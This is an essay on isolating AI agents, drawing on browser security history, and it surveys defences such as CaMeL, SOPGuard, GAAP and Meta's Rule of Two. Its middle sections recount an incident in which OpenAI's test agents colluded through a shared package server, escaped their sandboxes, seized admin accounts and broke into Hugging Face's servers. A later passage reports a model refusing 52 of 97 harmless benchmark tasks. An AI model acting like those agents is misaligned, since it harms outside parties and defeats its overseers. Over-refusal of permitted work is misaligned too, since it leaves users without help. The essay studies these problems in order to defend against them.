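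The comment under the recipe can still cause the reading model to return the wrong ingredients, but it can't add a step that opens the inbox, because the planner wrote the program before the agent fetched the page. Fixing the program in advance also makes the agent less flexible. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL doesn't let the agent revise its plan based on what it finds. If the grocer has no shallots, the agent can't look for a substitute unless the program already provides for one.

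CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. In Anthropic's February exercise, the user had pasted in a colleague's harmful prompt, so the planner would have treated the attacker's instructions as the user's, and separating planning from reading would not have helped. A policy on where credentials may be sent could still have blocked the transfer.

### Checking requests and approvals

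ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Controlling an agent by its clicks is difficult, because the same click can mean different things on different pages. A request usually shows more clearly what is about to happen, such as adding an item to a cart or changing a delivery address. ceLLMate uses a description of each website to translate its requests into such actions, and then compares them with a policy for the task.

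For the recipe, the policy could let the agent add items to the cart but block it from changing the address. This gives finer control than Origin Sets, which treat everything on the grocer's site alike. A fixed rule then decides whether a request fits the policy, but a model must first choose the right policy for a request in plain English. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach depends on correct policies and creates work for web developers.

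*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines a related attack that uses text injected into a page to get a browser agent to authorise access the user's task never mentioned. The agent may be on a legitimate site at the time, so an origin check wouldn't detect the attack. The proposed defence runs on the server behind the consent page, where it compares the requested access with what the task authorised, and requires no change to the model.

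### Following the data

A browser could also let the agent work freely across sites and track the data it handles. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to do this in BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels all the data the agent reads with its origin, and anything the model generates from that data inherits the labels. When the agent tries to write to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops the action and asks the user.

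SOPGuard reduced the leaks in the researchers' benchmark to zero. In the recipe task, it would interrupt when the agent first typed an ingredient into the grocer's search box, because the ingredient came from the recipe site. The user would approve, and would probably have to approve often in any task that combines two websites. A leak counts as prevented when SOPGuard stops it and asks the user, so the result doesn't measure how often a tired user would approve a harmful transfer. Users of Claude Code approve the vast majority of the requests they see.

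Stanley and colleagues try to reduce the number of questions the user must answer. Their system, GAAP, stores the user's private data as named items, and users are supposed to write "my age" in a request instead of the number. The agent writes its plan as code, and GAAP tracks each item through that code. Before an item goes to an outside party, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that party to have it. If the user hasn't decided, GAAP asks and saves the answer for later tasks.

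GAAP doesn't rely on the model, the web page or even the user's prompt being trustworthy, and it blocked every disclosure attack in its evaluation. It does need accurate descriptions of what each tool does with the data it receives, which Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write. Its guarantee also covers only confidentiality, so an agent hijacked by the recipe page couldn't send the user's passport number to a stranger but could still order flour the user didn't want.

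### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers, modelled partly on Chromium's Rule of 2. Where Chromium's rule concerns the properties of a piece of code, Meta's concerns what an agent can do in one session. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

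An unsupervised agent may have at most two of these. If a task needs all three and can't be split by starting again with an empty context, the agent has to be supervised by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages email. If it reads messages from anyone, can see the whole inbox and can send mail, an attacker could email it instructions to forward private correspondence. A developer can remove any one of the three properties. The assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or write drafts that a person has to approve before they are sent.

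The recipe task has all three properties if the user is logged in at the grocer. The agent reads a stranger's page, can see the user's address and past orders, and changes the cart. Splitting the task into separate sessions only partly helps, because a new session that sees only the grocer's site would still read product reviews by strangers, and the ingredient list from the earlier session comes from an untrusted page. A cautious developer would require the user to confirm the cart.

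Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. The web content stays in its context and may have hijacked it, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

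### Where judgement remains

| Remedy | What a fixed rule decides | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extended same-origin rule | Whether a request may go out | Nothing during the task |
| Origin Sets | Which pages reach the model, and where it can click and type | A model decides which sites the task needs |
| User Alignment Critic | That each action must pass the check | A model decides whether the action serves the user's goal |
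| IsolateGPT | That apps can't read each other's contexts | Which apps to use and what they may exchange |
| CaMeL | The sequence of steps, and where each piece of data may go | A model writes the plan |
| ceLLMate | Whether a request fits the policy | People write the site's policies, and a model chooses among them |
| SOPGuard and GAAP | Whether data may go to a destination without a new question | The user answers the questions |
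| Agents Rule of Two | That no unsupervised agent has all three properties | Developers decide what counts as untrustworthy or sensitive, and usually a person supervises the exceptions |

Trail of Bits' rule is the only one that needs no judgement during the task, but it also prevents the agent from using the recipe to fill the grocer's cart. The other designs allow this because a model or a person decides that the recipe and the grocer belong together. Chrome, CaMeL and ceLLMate are designed to make that decision before hostile text can influence it, or in a component that doesn't see the text. This follows the browser's principle of keeping checks outside the part that may be compromised.

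But the browser's check was easier to get right, because it only had to compare the scheme, host and port of two addresses, while relevance depends on what the user meant. If the user had asked the agent to buy whatever Anna requested in her last email, the inbox would be relevant, and Origin Sets would have to let the agent read it. The agent would then be able to shop while reading an inbox that any stranger can send email to.

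## Leaks through shared state

Processes, containers and separate contexts keep two parties apart only if nothing else connects them, but something usually does. Two websites may use the same cache, and two agents may download software from the same server. Anything both parties can read or change is shared state, and it can carry information between them even when the boundary works correctly.

### The confinement problem

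*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a company using a vendor's payroll program. The operating system can stop the program from opening any other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the payroll data to the vendor. The program could save a copy in a file for the vendor to collect later, or encode a little of the data in the bill it issues. It could also alternate between calculating and using the disk in a pattern that another program on the same computer could read from changes in the machine's speed.

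Lampson called the file a storage channel, because one program writes to it and another reads it. The bill is a legitimate channel, which is meant to carry information but here carries more than it should. The pattern of activity is a covert channel, a path that nobody intended to carry information. Browser researchers now use "covert channel" more broadly, for any unintended path that two cooperating parties use to communicate.

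A side channel lets one party learn something from the traces another leaves while doing its ordinary work. Spectre is an example, since the bank's page does nothing to help the attacker's script read its data. Developers can sometimes defend against side channels by rewriting a program so that it leaves fewer traces, but this does not work against a covert channel, where the sender leaves traces on purpose. Lampson noted that a sender with a suitable code can get a message through using any effect on the system, however small, although the message may travel very slowly.

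Lampson thought the simplest solution, forbidding a confined program from calling any other program, was impractical because even a request to the operating system is a call. He instead required that a confined program keep nothing from one run to the next, and that any program it calls be either trustworthy or confined in the same way. He thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels that are impractical to close, he suggested limiting how much information they can carry.

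### One cache for every website

Site isolation gave each website's pages their own memory, but pages from different sites still shared an HTTP cache, where the browser keeps copies of downloaded files for reuse. In *Intent to Implement*, a proposal to Chromium's developers, Sharma (2019) pointed out that Chrome had one such cache per user profile, regardless of origin or renderer process.

If a page requests a file and it arrives almost instantly, the file was probably in the cache, which suggests that the user has visited a site that uses it. Some websites display a particular image when a search finds nothing. An attacker's page could trigger a search on such a site and then check whether the image was in the cache to learn whether a certain word appeared in the user's own search results. This is a side channel because the searched site doesn't cooperate with the attacker.

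The cache also let cooperating parties communicate. An advertising company whose content appears on many websites could encode an identifier in a cached image on one site and retrieve it on another. Mozilla's *Firefox 85 Cracks Down on Supercookies* (2021) explains that such identifiers work like cookies but are much harder to delete or block. Neither leak requires reading another process's memory, so putting sites in separate processes doesn't prevent them.

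### Splitting caches and storage

Browser makers responded by giving each website its own section of the cache. Safari was the first to do this. It split its cache in 2013, according to Wilander's *Privacy Features in WebKit*, and also divided up the data that websites store in the browser.

Chrome began splitting its cache by site with version 86, in late 2020. According to Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site, Chrome had previously filed each item under the item's web address alone. It now also uses the site in the address bar and the site of the frame that made the request. If a.example and b.example both display a picture from x.example, Chrome downloads the picture twice. When the user returns to a.example, Chrome can still reuse the copy it saved for that site.

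Firefox 85 followed in January 2021. It split 11 caches, including those for images, fonts and the numerical addresses of websites. It also stopped different sites from sharing network connections, because trackers could recognise a user by the connection.

| Browser | Caches split by site | Other stored data split by site | Cookies of companies embedded in other sites | Measured cost of splitting the caches |
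|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | 2013 | 2013 | Blocked by default | No figure in WebKit's documentation |
| Chrome | From version 86, late 2020 | From version 115, 2023 | Allowed by default | Cache misses up about 3.6%, data loaded from the network up about 4% |
| Firefox | From version 85, January 2021 | By default as of version 103, 2022 | Separate for each site the user visits | Page-load times up 0.09–0.75% for most loads, and 1.32% at worst |

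The performance loss was small because much of what a browser reuses comes from repeat visits to the same site. In Chrome's early test, the share of data that came from the cache fell only from 39.1% to 37.8%. But in the discussion of Sharma's proposal, operators of services that supply popular fonts and scripts to many websites objected that the average did not reflect their losses. They had promised customers that a visitor would often have the file already. Some asked for a way to mark a file as safe to share.

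Josh Karlin, who worked on the change, replied that a file's popularity can fade. A script that thousands of sites use today might be on only one major site in two years, and its presence in the cache would then reveal a visit to that site. Anne van Kesteren added that a file's owner has no right to decide that revealing a visit is acceptable. Chrome adopted the split without an exemption for popular files.

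Firefox had tried blocking a list of known trackers. Mozilla's *Introducing State Partitioning* says that trackers could register new domains to get around the list, and that adding a newly found tracker to it commonly took months. Splitting the storage works without identifying trackers.

Chrome has gone less far with cookies. Google's *Storage Partitioning* confirms that the browser splits other kinds of storage for all users, but an advertiser embedded in two websites can still read the same cookie on both by default. In July 2024, Google abandoned its plan to phase out these third-party cookies, and in April 2025 it said it would keep offering them, the law firm Hunton reports. A company that wants to track people across sites in Chrome therefore has little need for the cache. Splitting the cache still prevents an ordinary website from using it to find out where its visitors have been.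 *Technical Report* (2025), a study of Google's Privacy Sandbox project, notes that Google kept the split after announcing the end of most of the project's other features.

### What browsers still share

The first version of Chrome's cache split missed some cases. When one site caused the browser to open a page from another, an attacker could still use loading times to learn about the user's earlier visits. *Intent to Ship* describes a later change to how Chrome caches these pages to address this.

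A browser's pages also share limits on some resources, such as how many network connections of certain kinds can be open at once. *Pool-Party* (Snyder, Karami and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary browser that can play only one video at a time. One site either plays a video or doesn't, and another site can tell which by trying to play its own. Using real limits, the researchers passed an identifier between cooperating sites in 0.6 seconds in Chrome and Edge, and in 7 seconds in Firefox and Tor Browser. Splitting caches and storage doesn't prevent this, because neither site stores anything.

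In Firefox and browsers based on it, the channel also connected private browsing windows with ordinary ones. A separate profile for an agent keeps the user's cookies away from it, but the agent's profile and the user's may still share limits of this kind. Safari's developers fixed one of the flaws that Snyder and colleagues reported, and Brave's developers fixed two. Google and Mozilla said they planned fixes.

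Some protections have created new leaks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, cites work showing that Chrome's site isolation introduced timing side channels between origins. The survey raises the question of whether browser makers could look for such channels before releasing a feature, instead of patching them afterwards.

Hardware is shared too, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models. Data centres can divide one GPU into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates two covert channels between such partitions, one through hardware counters and the other through the driver software. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a side channel between programs on separate GPUs in the same machine. The side channel worked across processes, containers and user accounts, and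 its detection score was 0.955 to 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect almost vanished when the two programs used different memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory. A data centre could therefore split this shared resource too, by assigning customers who don't trust each other to different controllers.

### Context and memory

A language model by itself nearly meets Lampson's condition that a confined program keep nothing between runs, because answering a prompt doesn't change the model. An agent's memory is therefore in its context, in files or on a server, where its operator can in principle inspect or delete it.

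An agent that reuses a context for a second task carries over everything from the first. In the OpenClaw-type agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, an incoming message or a scheduled job can start a new round of work. The harness then builds a prompt from the chat history, the user's preferences, long-term memory and descriptions of the installed skills, so text from an earlier task can influence a later one without any process reading another's memory. The obvious defence is to start each task with an empty context, as Trail of Bits' origin rule and Meta's Rule of Two require in some cases.

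Starting with an empty context helps less if the agent immediately reloads its old notes. Anthropic lists several things that persist between sessions, including a product's memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the working files of scheduled agents. A prompt injection that gets into any of these returns every time the agent starts. Anthropic says that persistent content makes up a growing share of agents' context, and that checking it with classifiers at the start of a session will need to become more common.

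The agents' own safety instructions offer little protection here. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-type agents keep their identity and preferences in text files, usually with warnings about prompt injection. Nothing outside the model enforces these warnings, and later text in the context can override them.

Safari deletes whatever a site's scripts have stored if the user goes seven days without clicking, tapping or typing on that site. An expiry date could also limit how long a planted memory lasts in an agent, but an agent has no equally clear sign that the user still wants a memory. The harness may load a memory file every day without the user ever looking at it.

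### Credentials, prompt caches and subagents

When many runs share a credential, each run gets every permission that any of them needs, and the service they log in to may be unable to tell them apart. OpenAI's research environment gave many agents the same login for an internal server, and they used it to communicate. Claude Cowork avoids this sharing by giving each session its own token, but separate credentials don't isolate agents if the service still lets one session read what another has written.

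Prompt caches can leak much as a browser's HTTP cache can. Agents send long prompts that begin the same way each time, so a provider can store and reuse the results of processing the beginning, which saves work and speeds up the response. If the provider shares the cache between customers, one customer can infer from a fast response that another has recently sent the same text. The corresponding defence against this side channel is to keep a separate cache for each customer, but the provider then has to process a common beginning once for every customer who uses it.

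Delegating part of a task to another agent, called a subagent, can improve isolation. For example, a subagent can read a hostile web page and return only a few structured facts, so the main agent never sees the page. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust the subagent's report more than the page, because the report comes from within its own system. If an injected instruction made it into the report, the main agent would then be more likely to follow it than if it had read the instruction on the page.

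The incident at OpenAI included a similar failure between agents of equal rank. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" and set a deadline. The second agent had no authority to give permission. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. SOPGuard's labels offer a firmer defence for data, but an agent couldn't use them to check whether another agent's approval is valid.

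### A message board on a package server

The incident began in OpenAI's research environment, where each training run or test had its own container. Many of these containers had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let agents fetch software from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and run by OpenAI. The server could connect to the internet to obtain packages, and many separate runs used it with the same credential.

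According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May 2026 an agent in a training run couldn't get a file its task required, so it left a message on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to find such messages the next day, and over time they added their own requests and replies. The agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, since the shared credential already gave them enough access. In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel, because the server existed to store things.

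By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, with some help from other agents' posts. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software, obtained administrator rights on the server. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the test. They recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

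### The repair and what followed

Heavy use by the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. When OpenAI investigated the next day, it found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. Rebuilding the server erased the messages.

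OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff elsewhere in the company had seen it in May, and the people who responded to the June alert had described it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it again just after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that didn't require the shared credential. OpenAI had removed the messages and the known flaws, but the agents still shared a server. Clearing a browser's cache has the same limitation, because it deletes a tracker's identifiers but lets the tracker store new ones.

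On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent reached the internet through the package server. The agent could call this server, and the server had its own connection to the internet, which is the situation Lampson's second condition was meant to prevent.

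The agents were looking for answers to their tests, and some suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

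Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board from 7 to 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The sandboxes were meant to keep the agents apart, but a single shared server let them work as a group.

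Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its involvement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity involving the package server's accounts. This alert came 11 days after the message board returned and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced the link publicly.

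On the day of the alert, agents in a new test, running a different internal model, found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used the keys to regain administrator access.

### The redesign

On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked the research containers' access to the server, and later removed the server from that environment. It also required these workloads to run in microVMs, and at first blocked all their outgoing connections.

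OpenAI's longer-term plan, published in August, prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access. Transitive access means reaching the internet through another service, as the agents did. When these workloads need internet content, they may use only a controlled service that provides cached copies. The plan applies independent network limits to the sandbox and to the surrounding cluster of machines, and adds controls to stop a workload from changing its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still reach.

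The plan treats supporting services as part of the boundary, whereas the July repair treated the server mainly as a faulty product. The plan is much closer to Lampson's rule that whatever a confined program calls must be trustworthy or confined. The remaining internet service still has to be trustworthy, because many workloads may depend on it as they once depended on the package server.

OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of what models write while they reason. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate may not predict how quickly the system would catch something unfamiliar.

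### The two histories compared

Chrome put web pages in sandboxed processes in 2008, separated sites in 2018 and split the cache those sites shared in 2020. OpenAI also started with separate containers and dealt with the server they shared only after agents had misused it. Sharing saves time and money, and a cache or package server doesn't look like a way around isolation until someone sends information through it.

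A browser can split its shared state before it isolates sites. Safari split its caches in 2013, while Apple was still working on site isolation in 2026. Apple wanted to stop advertisers from tracking people across sites, and shared storage was the main obstacle to that. A company that runs many agents could likewise start by separating the state they share.

An agent system that partitions shared state would first have to decide which agents belong together. Browsers already had origins and sites, but Chrome's developers still debated which to use for the cache. For OpenAI's tests, the natural unit was the single run, since the runs were supposed to be independent. A personal assistant has no such obvious unit, because a user may want it to remember on Tuesday what it learned on Monday, including facts from a stranger's email.

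Agents can also use shared state in ways nobody planned. When two websites pass an identifier through a cache, someone has written the code at both ends. OpenAI's agents had not arranged to communicate, and the first message was a request to any agent that happened to read it. An operator therefore can't assume that separate runs will stay separate just because no one has told them to communicate.

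## What isolation costs in usefulness

Isolating agents, including by separating the services they share, uses extra computing power, makes some tasks fail, takes up people's attention and can hide an agent's activity from a company's security staff. Researchers have measured the extra computing and the failed tasks in some detail. Most of the data on attention comes from Anthropic, and the evidence on lost visibility is a description without figures.

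### Computing time

*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that gives each app its own model session. To measure how much this slows an agent down, the paper compares the system with a second one built with the same features but no isolation. Both ran on GPT-4 with a set of standard test queries, and each query was timed until the full answer was complete. All permission requests were granted automatically, so the results leave out the time a person would spend deciding.

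Isolation in IsolateGPT added no more than 30% to the time for about three-quarters of the queries. Queries that needed one app took 39 seconds on average instead of 32. The gap was wider for queries that used several apps, which took 65 seconds instead of 30, and for those with ten or more, which took 127 instead of 58. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

Nearly all the extra time went into planning and retrieving stored information, which the central component and the separate sessions each have to do. Running the apps took a few thousandths of a second. The researchers expect faster and cheaper models to shrink the overhead, but such models also speed up the system without isolation, so the ratio between the two systems will stay much the same unless the isolated design needs fewer model calls. A real product could reduce those calls, for example by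 keeping sessions open between queries, whereas the test started every session from scratch.

The main delay with containers and virtual machines is in starting them. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts it at hundreds of milliseconds to seconds for either a fresh Docker container or a microVM restored from a saved copy. Someone who starts one agent for an hour's work will hardly notice. But some agents try many approaches to a problem and return to an earlier point whenever one fails. If a coding agent has deleted files and installed packages, the sandbox has to undo those changes, so it must save its state after almost every action.

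| Sandbox | Time to save its state | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container, saved and restarted | 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds | 1 to 10 seconds |
| Firecracker microVM | 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds | 120 to 700 milliseconds |
| CubeSandbox, based on virtual machines | 840 milliseconds | 644 milliseconds |
| E2B, based on virtual machines | 1,072 milliseconds | 425 milliseconds |
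| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds |

The first two rows are typical ranges, and the others are averages that Dong and colleagues measured on software-repair tasks. DeltaBox, their own system, is faster because it saves only what has changed since the last copy. In their tests, an average step changed about 12% of the memory in use and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, much as Chrome starts a new renderer while it waits for the network. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total running time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The fastest restores require a ready copy in memory, but without one DeltaBox needed only about 9 milliseconds.

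### Tasks that fail

CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before any outside text can influence it, which reduces the agent's usefulness far more than a delay would. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack, along with a set of prompt injections. Researchers measure usefulness by counting how many of the ordinary tasks the agent completes when there are no injections.

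*AgentSys* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, completed 63.5% of tasks without protection and 30.0% with CaMeL. CaMeL also reduced the share of successful attacks from 30.7% to zero.

Newer models lose less usefulness when isolated. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. The adaptation hardly changed the average completion rate, so the results are roughly comparable with those from the original benchmark. They also used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment in which a model grades the results.

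| Model | AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Industrial tasks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |

On the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4.1 lost half of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost less than a sixth. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its figures there are misleadingly low. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. But it lost 21 points on the industrial tasks, more than GPT-4.1 did, so a stronger model doesn't always lose less. Most of these figures have a margin of error of six to ten points.

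Most of the failures happened because a CaMeL agent can't revise its plan once it sees the data. In several industrial tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the specified machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program that had requested the data continued because it had no check for the mismatch. This is worse than a refusal, since the user may get a wrong answer that looks right.

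The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a small, one-time job for developers. Securing the messages between agents is harder to do without losing performance. A stricter version of CaMeL, which keeps outside data out of the instructions that agents give one another, lowered GPT-5.5's score on the AgentDojo tasks further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

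Agents that work from screenshots are harder to isolate because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the protected agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and used 1.88 times as many tokens.

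That 57% includes every task the agent completed in at least one of five attempts, and in practice someone would have to work out which attempt had succeeded. On the first attempt the agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. Fides, a similar design that consults the planner again at every step, did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

The measured loss of usefulness depends heavily on the benchmark. In tests by its developers, IsolateGPT gave as many correct final answers as the version without isolation. *AgentSys*, which presents a competing design, found that IsolateGPT cut the completion rate on AgentDojo by more than half. The two evaluations used different models and tasks, so they may both be correct, but the first doesn't establish that isolating apps preserves usefulness in general.

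*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, a system that restricts what an agent's tools may do, and found that it reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified CaMeL-style check reduced usefulness less, but it also did little to stop attacks. The researchers had adapted both defences to agents that run shell commands, and caution that the results don't apply to every version of either.

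### Approval and attention

Instead of blocking a risky action, a designer can have the agent ask the user for permission. The task can then go ahead, but only if someone stops to decide. Anthropic found from its usage data that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they consider a plan more carefully than the hundredth shell command. The paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands and did worse as the session went on, which is more direct evidence of approval fatigue.

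Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A strict approval system can therefore protect people less than a more lenient one that they leave on.

A tighter boundary can reduce the need for approval. If an agent's commands could affect anything on the computer, someone has to judge each one. If the agent can write only in one folder and has no network access, the worst it can do is damage that folder, and a user with a backup may be happy to accept that risk once and let the agent work for hours. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84% this way, and the company also provides a ready-made container in which the agent can run without any approvals. Browsers likewise run a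 stranger's script without the user's approval because the script can reach so little. They require approval only when a page tries to use something outside its sandbox, such as the camera.

Being able to undo changes makes this easier. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers proposed a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate until the user has seen their effects, and that can reverse them. The user can then judge the result once instead of approving many separate steps.

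Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode's screening model is meant partly for these cases.

Its error rates show a direct trade-off between safety and convenience. A fast first check, tuned to be cautious, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees. Adding a slower second check of the actions flagged by the first reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

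The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 17% is higher than the 11% of planted commands that auto mode missed in the later study with paid testers. This may be because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an overeager action often looks like a sensible way to finish the job.

A wrongly blocked action causes little disruption by comparison. Claude usually finds another way, and Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though some of that difference may be because the heaviest users are most likely to turn it on.

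### What security staff can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. When security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. The agent was running inside a virtual machine, which looks like a single program from the host. The boundary that keeps Claude away from the rest of the computer also blocks the monitoring software.

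As a partial remedy, administrators can retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The company also points out that when a hostile tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

A company that must monitor every computer to stay compliant may be unable to use a product if its monitoring software can't inspect the product's virtual machine, however strong the isolation is. Putting the monitoring software inside the virtual machine would help, but code that took over the machine might then be able to disable it. A monitor on the host would need a new connection through the isolation boundary.

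Some forms of isolation make an agent easier to inspect. Foerster and colleagues note that a CaMeL-style agent writes its entire plan before it acts, so a person or a program can review the plan first. An ordinary agent has no such plan because it decides each step after seeing the result of the last.

### Whether agents can follow the browser's path

Chrome made site isolation the default once it used only about a tenth more memory and broke few websites. Users didn't have to approve anything, and most never knew about the change. The computing overhead of isolating agents also seems to be falling. IsolateGPT's overhead on most queries was already below that of Gazelle, the research browser, which took about 44% longer to load a website. Saving and restoring a sandbox with DeltaBox adds almost no overhead.

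The tasks that isolation prevents are a bigger obstacle, because an agent's task is often to combine data from several websites, which a browser rarely has to do. Parker says Chrome's developers couldn't find the right balance without seeing how their restrictions affected real tasks. They planned to adjust the restrictions after release to remove unnecessary friction.

Some researchers expect better design and better models to reduce the loss of usefulness. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered most. With their design, three very different screen-operating models scored within about three percentage points of one another on the same 60 tasks. They therefore expect stronger planners to complete more tasks without loosening the isolation, and GPT-5.5's results with CaMeL support this expectation. AgentSys did slightly better than an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, which its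 developers credit to how it manages the agent's memory. Isolation keeps irrelevant text out of the context as well as hostile text, so it needn't always make an agent less capable.

The history of browsers is somewhat encouraging here too. The document.domain feature once hindered finer isolation, but Chrome now blocks it by default. The makers of tools and websites could similarly adapt to isolated agents, for example by publishing the output formats that CaMeL's planner needs.

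Others regard the trade-off as unavoidable, at least for now. Meta presents its Rule of Two as necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. It accepts that some uses people want won't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes that other models may eventually be able to supervise agents, which would require less human attention but bring back errors like those of auto mode.

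Isolation also has a limit that better planning can't remove. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs like CaMeL have a fundamental difficulty when the steps of a task are in the untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the guide on its website. However capable the planner is, it can't know which commands the agent should run without reading the guide, but reading the guide exposes it to hijacking.

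How much usefulness an agent loses to isolation depends on the task. When an agent compares prices at ten shops, the steps are predictable and the websites only supply the numbers, so stronger planners should recover most of the usefulness now lost. When the next step depends on text written by a stranger, the designer can narrow the agent's permissions, ask a person to check, or trust the model to resist malicious instructions, and each option has a drawback. The benchmark results don't show how common the second kind of task is, because completion rates don't separate the reasons a plan fixed too early failed. It may have lacked a step that a better planner would have foreseen, or one that no planner could have known about.

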